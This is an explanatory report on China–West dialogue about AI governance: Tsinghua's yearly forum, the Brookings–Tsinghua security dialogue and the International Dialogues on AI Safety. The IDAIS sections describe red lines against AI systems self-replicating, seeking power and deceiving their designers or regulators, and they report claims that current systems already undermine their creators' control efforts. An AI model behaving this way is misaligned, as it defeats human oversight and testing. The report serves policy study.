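# Tsinghua's AI governance forum and China–West dialogue on AI

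## The forum: who runs it, who attends and what it produces

The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum is a yearly conference on the rules that governments, companies and international bodies should set for artificial intelligence. Tsinghua University in Beijing has run it since December 2020, at first alone and since 2023 with universities in Hong Kong, Singapore and Australia. The speakers are academics, officials, company executives and UN staff, and part of the programme is livestreamed. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that has chaired sessions at the forum, calls it "arguably the most significant governance-focused AI conference in China".

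Chinese and American companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, yet the two governments opened official talks on AI only in 2024. Universities, think tanks and groups of scientists have held other talks. Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who cannot make commitments for their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join the experts in an unofficial capacity.

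*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits Track II statements with informing later official negotiations. Its two examples, statements from Ditchley in England and from Beijing, came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which are meetings of senior scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the forum's best-known speakers, have taken part in IDAIS.

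### Two institutes at Tsinghua

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) founded the forum. Its dean is Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a separate Tsinghua think tank on foreign and security policy, is the Chinese host of a closed dialogue on AI with the Washington-based Brookings Institution.

Some people have held posts at both CISS and I-AIIG. Xiao Qian is a deputy director of CISS and a vice dean of I-AIIG, and moderated a session in Shanghai in July 2026 under the latter title, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was the founding head of CISS and has been honorary dean of I-AIIG, though those titles may have changed. The forum's programmes list Xue as dean of I-AIIG or of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international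 master's college, but don't mention a post at CISS. Chen Qi, then a deputy director of CISS, spoke at the 2023 forum. These overlaps make it easy for ideas to pass between the public conference and the closed dialogue, but they don't show that any did.

### Seven editions

Tsinghua's forum began small, with 70 guests and a little over 200 people online at the first edition, according to I-AIIG's *About Previous Forums* (2024). The UN Development Programme (UNDP) was the international partner. I-AIIG released a white paper on that edition during the 2021 G20 summit, but nothing indicates that the G20 took it up. By 2022 the organisers were counting more than 7 million livestream views, a figure that reflects clicks in China's very large online market more than exchange with people abroad. Foreigners did attend in those years, and *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance*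 (Song and Luan, 2021) lists experts from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Australia among those at the second edition.

The forum left mainland China in 2023, when the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) became co-host. About 600 people attended, according to the university's press release, *HKUST and Tsinghua University Jointly Organize International AI Forum* (PR Newswire, 2023). The National University of Singapore (NUS) hosted the next forum, and Koh, Norhashim and colleagues wrote it up as rapporteurs in *International AI Coorperation and Governance Forum*.

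The 2025 edition in Melbourne ran from 26 to 28 November, although accounts of its dates differ. I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2026) lists a public lecture on the evening of Wednesday 26 November and the main forum on Thursday 27 and Friday 28 November, which is why some accounts describe a two-day forum and others a three-day one. The Melbourne host's own page, CAIDE's *AI, Society and the Digital Divide*, also gives 26–28 November. I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) gives the opening day as "November 27 (Wednesday)", but that day was a Thursday. The same article has a posting date of 10 November, before the event, while a second copy, I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025 Opens* (2025), is dated 8 December.

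The latest edition took place at HKUST on 2 December 2026. Xinhua reporter 谢 (2026) gives the hosts and theme in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*. Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* reports two summit dialogues and four sub-forums.

| Dates and place | Hosts | Theme | Attendance | Western speakers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 Dec 2020, Tsinghua | I-AIIG | International AI Cooperation and Governance in the Post-COVID World | 70 guests, over 200 online | Not named | I-AIIG |
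| 4–5 Dec 2021, Tsinghua | Tsinghua | To Build a Balanced and Inclusive AI Governance System | Over 70 experts from 20 countries; over 500 participants | From the US, UK, France, Italy and others; not named | I-AIIG; Song and Luan |
| 9–10 Dec 2022, Tsinghua | Tsinghua | AI Governance and International Cooperation for a Resilient Future | Over 100 experts from over 20 countries | Not named | I-AIIG |
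| 8–9 Dec 2023, Hong Kong | Tsinghua, HKUST | Developing a Global Framework for AI Governance | Over 50 experts; about 600 attending | Yoshua Bengio, Brad Smith (Microsoft), Wendy Hall, Stephen Cave | PR Newswire; Concordia AI |
| 2–3 Dec 2024, Singapore | NUS, Tsinghua, HKUST | International Cooperation on AI Governance | 4 keynote speakers, 53 panellists | Martin Hellman, Wendy Hall, Jade Leung | Koh and colleagues |
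| 26–28 Nov 2025, Melbourne | University of Melbourne, Tsinghua, NUS, HKUST | Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits? | Nearly 100 experts | Stuart Russell, Jeannie Paterson | I-AIIG; I-AIIG |
| 2 Dec 2026, Hong Kong | HKUST, Tsinghua, NUS | Co-creating a trustworthy, safe and inclusive AI future (translated, shortened) | No total given | British participants; not named | 谢; Legal Daily |

### Hong Kong, December 2023

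The 2023 forum met five weeks after the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave a keynote on the first day. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, gave one on the second. He spoke about two ways of managing the risks of the most advanced AI. Democratic governance puts the public interest and regulation first, while what he called techno-libertarianism puts autonomy and innovation first.

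The best-documented session, on 9 December, covered the safety of frontier AI (highly capable models that can do many kinds of task). Concordia AI chaired it and published a summary of each speaker's remarks. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, spoke first. He said large models show unexpected abilities but also hallucinate and lack robustness, and called for a "third generation" of AI based on methods that people can interpret.

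Four speakers then discussed what scientists and developers could do. Michael Sellitto of the American company Anthropic explained its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which security requirements rise in steps as models become more dangerous. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, spoke about anticipating how models will progress and understanding how they work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned that some frontier models may be unsuitable for open release. Zhou Bowen of Tsinghua argued for governing models throughout their life cycle, citing existential risk as one reason. In the discussion, Zhou said that aligning a model with human values would one day take more computing power than training it, and that spending on alignment should therefore grow. The panel agreed that testing models for dangerous abilities was important and that current tests were limited.

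The second half dealt with governments. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the EU's risk-tiered legislation with the American executive order and concluded that cooperation was still possible. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai, argued that technical alignment could not replace outside auditing. Chen Qi of CISS and Angela Zhang of the University of Hong Kong agreed that governments would have to shift their focus from competition, such as export control, to common interests. Their view is close to the official Chinese position on American chip restrictions, and Concordia's summary records no reply from the Americans present.

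That summary comes from the session's organiser and mostly covers points of agreement, so it is a poor guide to how much the participants disagreed. It does establish that staff of two leading American AI companies publicly discussed safety with senior Tsinghua scientists. At the close, Concordia released a Chinese-language draft, *Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety*, written with I-AIIG, the Shanghai AI Lab and another Tsinghua centre. The draft existed before the session opened, so the day's talks cannot have shaped it, though its authors were still collecting comments for a public version in 2024.

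### Melbourne, November 2025

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the main Western name in Melbourne. In his account, developers train current models as opaque black boxes whose behaviour is getting harder to predict or verify. I-AIIG reports three proposals from him:

- product-based regulation, which would bring AI under the sort of rules that govern other goods on sale;
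- oversight of high-risk systems on the pattern of pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, two industries in which a regulator must be satisfied before use begins;
- a redesign of AI architectures, so that people can verify whether a system is aligned with what they intend.

The third is by far the most demanding, because it implies that no amount of supervision will make current designs safe enough. Russell said that without such changes the world would face serious accidents, "perhaps on the scale of Chernobyl".

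The timetable allotted Russell a "short address" in an hour-long plenary with four other speakers. One of them, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese computing laboratory, presented China's "AI+ Action Plan" of August 2025, which set targets for widespread use of intelligent applications by 2027 and full integration by 2030. Russell's call for approval before use and Gong's national timetable for rapid adoption were an obvious subject for debate, but the published accounts contain no exchange between the two men. Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025*, on the university's main website, names Russell but omits his proposals, apart from a general reference to "regulatory approaches for high-risk systems".

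One panel, with members from Tsinghua, Microsoft and two Australian universities, had an hour to draw up a shared map of priority safety risks with proposed actions. The ethics organisation Globethics moderated the panel, and its *Global experts map path forward for AI safety in Melbourne* (2025) says the members contributed to such a map.

The forum regularly produces outcome reports, and I-AIIG's *Outcome Report* page lists one for each edition from 2021 to 2025. I-AIIG's *Outcome Report* (2026) on the Melbourne edition appeared on 24 February 2026. In the Singapore report, for example, Koh and colleagues summarise each panel's views collectively and seldom attribute a view to a person. Some of the content is substantial. The safety panel proposed global "red lines" for AI risk and hoped for an agreed definition of AI safety by 2025. But four rapporteurs wrote the text and the participants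 did not negotiate it, so a government could not read it as a position that Chinese and Western experts had jointly accepted.

### Fewer Americans, and less safety?

Programmes or detailed speaker lists exist for only three years, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They rarely give nationality, so speakers are counted here by employer. At least six speakers in the accounts of Hong Kong came from American companies or think tanks: Smith, Sellitto, Ba, Frank, and one each from Meta and LinkedIn. At least three Singapore speakers had posts in American universities or company research: Hellman of Stanford, Li Bo of Illinois and Chicago, and Pascale Fung of Meta, who sent a video. Russell is the only speaker on the Melbourne agenda from an American university. Google and Microsoft also took part, Google through its policy director for Australia and New Zealand.

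The American presence seems to have shrunk, and it has shifted from senior figures and safety staff towards regional representatives. It is much less clear whether politics explains this. Companies tend to send whoever is nearest, Melbourne is a long way from California, and the main day there fell on Thanksgiving. No conclusion is possible for 2026. Legal Daily's short report mentions mainland Chinese, Singaporean and British speakers and people from international organisations in the summit dialogues, but it doesn't give a full speaker list.

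The forum's panels gave more attention to development and education in 2025 than in 2024, though the titles in the table show no simple move from safety to inclusion. "Inclusive" appeared in 2021, two years before the frontier safety session, and the 2026 theme has both words. The panels are better evidence than the titles. In 2024, Singapore had one panel with officials from the British and Singaporean AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office, another on testing models and a third on safety in deployed products. Of the seven panels on the 2025 Melbourne agenda, one covered safety risks and one covered technical methods for responsible AI. The other five covered universities, AI literacy, industry, human development, and languages with little training data. None of the Melbourne safety panellists came from a government safety institute or a specialist frontier laboratory. The host probably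 influenced the choice of topics, since the Melbourne centre works on digital ethics and several panels included staff from its own university.

### Does it count as Track II?

There is a fair case that it does. Universities convene the forum, most speakers represent only themselves, and nothing said there binds a state. The UN partners make it easier for people who might avoid a purely Chinese event to attend. Speakers can also be candid in front of an audience. In Singapore, Guo Yike, HKUST's provost, gave an account that an American official could learn something from. He described how hard it had been to buy computing hardware for Hong Kong's first GPT-style system under an embargo. He said aligning the system was also a problem, because following GPT's principles risked conflict with national policy, while following Beijing's standards fit poorly with "one country, two systems".

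The forum does not fit the usual model of Track II dialogue, in which a small group meets repeatedly in private so that people can try out concessions without having to defend them at home. The forum is livestreamed, which removes that protection, and its speakers change from year to year. Its UN partners also steer the agenda towards questions that concern every country and away from those that divide two countries. Nor does the forum fit Track 1.5, which depends on officials taking part in a personal capacity, because officials appear there in their official roles. The guests of honour in 2023 included a deputy commissioner of China's foreign ministry in Hong Kong and a deputy director of Beijing's liaison office, and the EU's envoy to Hong Kong and Macao gave an address.

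The second case is stronger. The forum is a public conference where people active in Track II meet. The Melbourne agenda also included a speakers' dinner and a closing lunch with a roundtable. Private, Track II-style conversation may well happen at such events, but no published account records any.

### How close I-AIIG is to the government

Concordia AI recommends the forum's discussions as a way to understand Chinese thinking, but does not assess how far I-AIIG speaks for the state. The forum's record gives some indication. In 2021 a vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body set out the government's approach to AI at the forum. Yang Bin, who chairs I-AIIG's management committee, spent most of his 2024 speech listing Beijing's diplomatic initiatives on AI and backing the UN as the place to coordinate them. At the 2026 forum, Hong Kong's justice secretary said officials had completed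 a first review of more than 600 existing laws and were considering AI legislation, according to Eastmoney's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026).

I-AIIG also runs a forum each July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the state's backing is more obvious. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks at the 2025 conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on it. I-AIIG's 2026 forum there drew more than 300 people and launched, among other things, a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries and a framework for governing AI agents.

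This evidence suggests that a Western visitor will hear views within the range the government accepts, though it doesn't prove that officials direct what I-AIIG's scholars say. Hearing those views is useful for learning Chinese policy, but less so for finding where that policy might be flexible. Xue or Yang could plausibly pass foreign speakers' views on to officials in Beijing, but no published record of the forum shows this happening.

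Xue also spoke on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, at a public meeting on existential risks from AI convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. According to the transcript, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue called international efforts fragmented and blamed uncertainty about the risks, technology that outpaces regulation, and geopolitics. He defended China's step-by-step regulation while granting that it "still has weaknesses and problems", and rejected the idea of a US–China race. He proposed cooperation on safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols, which is more specific than most of what is in the forum's published summaries. Sanders had no power to negotiate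 for the United States, and the transcript does not connect the proposals to the forum.

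## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The closed dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution is slightly older and much narrower than the forum. Since October 2019, American and Chinese specialists have met about twice a year to discuss military uses of AI and, in recent rounds, the dangers of terrorists misusing AI and of people losing control of it. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 14 rounds by June 2026. Brookings calls it a dialogue on AI and "national security", while CISS says "international security". Both describe it as Track II.

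### Who takes part and who pays

Fu Ying started the project with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. Xiao and Zhu (2024) report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two institutions choose topics, formats and participants together and hold in-person meetings in third countries. The institutions kept to two meetings a year even when relations between their governments were at their worst, though progress was halting. CISS reports that more than 20 people took part in the fifth round, held by video link in October 2021. More than 40 attended the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026 (CISS, 2026).

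Funding for the dialogue came from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, according to Brookings' April 2024 article *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The article describes the meeting places as "neutral countries", although Munich is in Germany, a US ally.

The Chinese team has been fairly stable. All five people who wrote the June 2026 papers were already on the team list in CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Most people on that list are scholars of security, law or technology, and two are retired senior colonels. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The group that wrote CISS's glossary also included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology,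 a military university. On the American side, Colin Kahl was undersecretary of defense for policy under President Biden, according to Brookings (2025).

Xiao and Zhu also say that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. This is a documented link to both governments, and no similar link has been published for the forum. The observers bring the dialogue close to Track 1.5. But officials may not have read the reports, and CISS has its own reasons to stay close to officials because several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, commission research from it.

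### Points of agreement

By April 2024, Brookings could list several views that the two sides shared. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that people should oversee or control such weapons, and that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

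Neither side had to concede much to accept the views on law and oversight, because both governments had already taken similar positions. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2022 Chinese working paper calls for weapons to stay under human control. The nuclear point was more specific, and Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle in November 2024.

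CISS's accounts of the 2025 rounds list more topics than agreements. In Munich that February, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk, and each side supplied its own definitions for nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In Dubai in November, they discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and ran two scenario exercises, one on threats from non-state actors and one on AI systems that behave inconsistently. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) credits the round with improving mutual understanding but sets out no new common position.

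### The glossaries, and what "autonomous weapon" means

The teams decided early on that they needed a glossary, because the same English word could mean different things to each of them. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. Xiao and Zhu write of "consensus on 25 terms", but Brookings says that the teams compared their governments' definitions rather than looking for shared ones. The published texts support the Brookings version, since they are separate documents with different definitions. The 25 are therefore probably terms that both sides agreed to interpret.

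Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), following the Pentagon's wording, defines "autonomous weapons" as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The definition expressly includes weapons that a supervising operator can override.

The Chinese entry, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), divides these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and proposes to ban only the unacceptable. Following China's 2022 working paper, a weapon in the banned group has at least five features:

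- it carries enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission;
- nobody can stop it after activation;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns and extends its own functions in ways that people cannot predict.

The American team considers a drone an autonomous weapon if it circles over an area, finds radar stations and attacks them by itself, even while an operator watches and can call it off. Such a drone cannot be an unacceptable autonomous weapon under the Chinese test, because the operator can stop it.

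If the two governments then announced that they would both renounce "autonomous weapons that escape human control", American officials might believe that China had given up drones of this kind. China could go on deploying them and consider itself fully compliant, while American officials would think it had broken its promise. China would also have conceded very little, since few armies would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately.

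The Chinese team's definition of "meaningful human control" is, if anything, stricter than the American one. The team notes that the phrase is not an official military term, and takes it to mean that a person confirms critical steps, including the moment before a strike. The American definition requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a properly tested weapon and trained operators. An operator who knew enough when launching the drone might meet the American standard without confirming each strike.

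In a newer pair of definitions, Brookings uses "loss of control" for situations in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the entry in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), gives a similar general definition but adds a case from a Chinese safety framework, in which extremists use a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. In that case, the model may be doing exactly what its user asks. If a Chinese official used an emergency line to report a "loss of control", an American could start looking for a runaway system when the real problem was a terrorist plot.

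### Joint papers on crises and misuse

Brookings has also published sets of essays in which members of the two teams respond to one another. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson models a military crisis in four phases. In the first, a technical failure or a government's use of an AI-enabled system starts the crisis. The other side then observes an action, suffers its effects and responds, perhaps by retaliating. If the response also relies on AI, a second failure can worsen the crisis.

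Sisson offers three ways to rank the possible triggers, since they cannot all be regulated at once. Governments could multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system, or start with the technology closest to military use. Sisson concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities and no reason to trust one method over the others.

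Kahl replies that limits on military AI would be hard to verify. Software with military uses can sit on civilian networks, and a drone that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. Inspections thorough enough to tell the difference might expose military secrets. He therefore suggests "no-regrets" measures, such as advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled systems and a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, would begin with technology that is nearly ready for use while watching for surprises. He also warns that "human control" often amounts to a formal approval with little chance to intervene, which is a problem for any agreement that relies on the phrase.

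Xiao Qian's reply is more political. Xiao sees a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure, and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward".

A second set of essays deals with terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan wants the two countries to adopt common safety guidelines, so that a terrorist who is refused help by one country's models cannot get it from the other's. Chan also proposes that they share information about people who try to misuse AI. Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, broadly agrees but opposes wide limits on the spread of AI capabilities, because these could hold back poorer countries.

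Sun goes further than Qi on this point. In the Chinese-language collection *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Sun recommends multilateral export controls on highly capable models and key equipment. Sun thinks current controls mainly serve technological competition, but grants that they help somewhat to keep powerful models away from unidentified users. This is a notable concession from a scholar at a Beijing think tank, given how strongly China objects to American controls.

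### The 2026 papers and the appearance in Geneva

In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to restart official talks on AI. In their June papers, Xiao and colleagues disagree about how much those talks should cover. Sun advises the governments to build on principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues", and to put more effort into civilian risks. Qi would move faster, making military AI a core security issue on a par with nuclear weapons and opening a channel for AI incidents. The governments would use the channel to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local or faked, and could assign blame later. Qi is closer than Sun to the position of the American organisers, who in 2024 urged the governments to discuss military AI directly.

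Dong Ting, another CISS fellow, notes that years of US–China talks have covered weapons, biosecurity and cybersecurity, but disinformation has hardly come up except as an accusation. Dong proposes that during a major incident the governments take a few hours to check AI-generated material before responding politically, and that each side make its labels of origin readable by the other's systems. Dong also proposes publishing more official material in a form that chatbots can draw on. This could improve the facts in chatbots' answers, but it would also help governments spread their own version of events.

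Lu Chuanying of Tongji University compares the two countries' approaches to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. Lu argues that the United States concentrates on building ever stronger models, while China spreads computing power and applications through the economy. Lu declines to rank the two strategies. Xiao argues that most of the change should come from Washington, where talk of "winning the AI race" leaves little room for cooperation.

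Xiao also took the dialogue's work to a wider audience in mid-2026, sharing a stage with R. David Edelman, a former American official and long-standing participant in the dialogue, at a UN conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva. Ryan Hass of Brookings interviewed Edelman there for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", which is hard to reconcile with Xiao's earlier view that trust has to be rebuilt first.

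By September Xiao had moved closer to Edelman. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes starting with misuse by non-state actors, where the two countries' interests overlap most, and naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the official talks. Xiao still thinks some minimum of confidence is needed, and asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. American officials may well find that hard to accept, because it would let the schedule of talks influence the timing of export controls.

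### Is a dialogue without officials worth having?

Hass told Edelman that he had met scepticism about Track II inside and outside government. The sceptics doubt that people without official posts can achieve much, and the dialogue's record partly supports them. Its experts cannot sign an agreement, and either government can ignore their recommendations. Six years of meetings have produced definitions, essays and fairly general principles. Qi writes that such dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example.

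Edelman accepts that participants are not the government and that Track II can never claim better access than official talks. He thinks it is useful because experts can look for possible overlap between the two countries' policies while governments keep "total deniability" and remain free to take up or drop any idea. Officials also have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every issue, so they depend on outsiders to do that work. He compares Track II to a UN group of experts on cybersecurity, whose conclusions governments were also free to ignore.

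Hass and Edelman are defending a project in which they both take part, and neither mentions a drawback of deniability, which is that outsiders will struggle to show that a government ever used an idea it can disown. Still, the glossaries are good evidence for their side. Two teams of scholars can discover with little harm that they mean different things by "autonomous weapon", whereas the same discovery would be far more damaging if two governments made it after signing an agreement or in the middle of a crisis.

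Xiao makes a related argument about an "expertise-authority gap". Companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, but governments have the power to act on it, so somebody has to connect them. The dialogue only partly does this, since CISS's 2024 list includes scholars and retired officers but nobody whose stated affiliation is an AI company.

### Links to the forum

Xiao, who has held posts at both CISS and I-AIIG, is the clearest documented link between the dialogue and the forum's organisers. Another link is Chen Qi, whom CISS named as a member of the dialogue team in April 2024, four months after Chen spoke at the forum in Hong Kong. Both channels also involve Tsinghua.

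The two have less in common in subject matter. None of the seven panels in Melbourne was about military AI, which has been the dialogue's main subject. In the June 2026 papers, CISS lists Brookings, the Swiss-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, the UN's disarmament research institute and the Red Cross as partners in its AI project, but not I-AIIG or the forum.

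## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Senior computer scientists and governance experts, mainly from China, North America and Europe, have met five times since October 2023 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They aim for one text they can sign together, and have issued a joint statement each time. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams instead publish separate opinions.

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell convened the first meeting. Yao, a Turing Award winner, is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). FAR.AI, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, ran the event with Russell's research centre and Britain's Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and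 Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has organised the series since. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and is now independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It takes no money from corporate AI labs.

In Beijing and Venice, the scientists spent the first day on technical and political questions and turned the discussion into a statement. On the second day they presented it to officials or former officials. Participants don't have to sign the statement. Tsinghua AIR reports that more than 20 experts came to the first meeting, and only some of them signed. The organisers' accounts leave out who writes the first draft and what the group drops to reach agreement.

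### Oxford and Beijing: from the idea of red lines to a list

The "Oxford" meeting took place on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near the city. The statement came out at the end of the month, just before the Bletchley summit. Its 19 signatories wrote that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They asked governments to register models above a set level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits, and they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked for "clear red lines" that would force the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, but did not say what the lines should be. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text.

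The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, filled that gap. The Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, was the local partner, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the group. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five limits:

- **Replication and improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar ability, without explicit human approval and help.
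- **Power:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

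The limit on deception protects the other four, since a system that could deceive its testers could pass any test of whether it respects those limits. Words like "unduly" and "substantially" are imprecise, and the signatories asked for methods that would let regulators measure compliance. They put the burden of proof on developers. Their boldest proposal was to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's AI rules. This would require China and the United States to let outsiders judge their domestic regulation, which neither is likely to accept soon.

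### Venice: safety cases and verification

The Berggruen Institute, which has also funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, co-hosted the third meeting at its palace in Venice in September 2024. Its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The statement's main slogan, that AI safety is a "global public good", had already appeared in the Oxford text. The new material was about how governments could find out whether a system was safe.

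Under the proposed "safety assurance framework", governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to give its national authority a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

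The framework builds on voluntary company policies like the one Anthropic's Michael Sellitto had explained at the Hong Kong forum nine months earlier, but its requirements go far beyond theirs. The signatories concede that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, so it is hard to see how a developer could write a convincing quantitative case for a current system.

The verification proposals, which deal with trust between countries, call for research into ways for a state to check a developer's test results without exposing confidential information. Later, states might perhaps also check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The possible tools are independent audits, software that records what was done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Kahl also worries about protecting secrets during inspections of military AI. International funds would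 pay for the research and grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI development, a softer demand than the one-third in the first two statements.

The Venice statement also proposed an international body where national safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reports and emergency plans. Futurism complained that the statement was detailed about remedies but "relatively vague" about the risks. That criticism is fair if the statement is read alone, although the statement refers readers to the Beijing red lines.

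### Shanghai: deception in existing systems

The risks were the main subject of the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which the Safe AI Forum hosted with the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the meeting's statement gives examples of AI systems that already undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The scientists asked for safety evaluations before and after release, red lines that countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, whose head Brian Tse signed the statement, says that much of it repeated earlier statements, but that it now treated the danger as present rather than mostly future.

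### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, focused more narrowly on cyberattacks and biological attacks by terrorists, criminals or lone individuals who use AI. Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted it. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in both languages.

The signatories argue that AI enables more people to cause harm and increases how much harm they can cause. They consider cyberattacks the more urgent problem. They write that frontier systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and can finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. They forecast that within a year non-state actors with "minimal capacity" would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. This forecast will be much easier to check than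 the Oxford warning about coming decades, because it comes due in April 2027.

The main proposal on cyberattacks is for governments and developers to jointly set capability thresholds. A model that reached one would have to be tested, and its developer would delay the release if necessary. The signatories want "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to set these rules. Delaying a release would give people time to repair the security flaws that the model can find. This matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download them, and they can't be recalled afterward.

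Developers would also give trusted defenders early access to new models and check the identity of people who use the most capable ones. Governments and companies would share signs of attacks across borders. For the longer term, the statement recommends public investment in replacing old systems, in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification.

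The signatories write that, in biology, frontier systems have gone in two years from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. The evidence on practical work is more modest, showing that as of mid-2025 systems could help non-experts with some laboratory steps. The signatories would give only vetted users access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets until defences improve.

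How to do that depends on the type of model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can verify users, watch for misuse and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer control access, so the signatories recommend removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data beforehand. They expect this to slow the spread of such abilities but don't consider it a lasting solution. They also want tiered official oversight, modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

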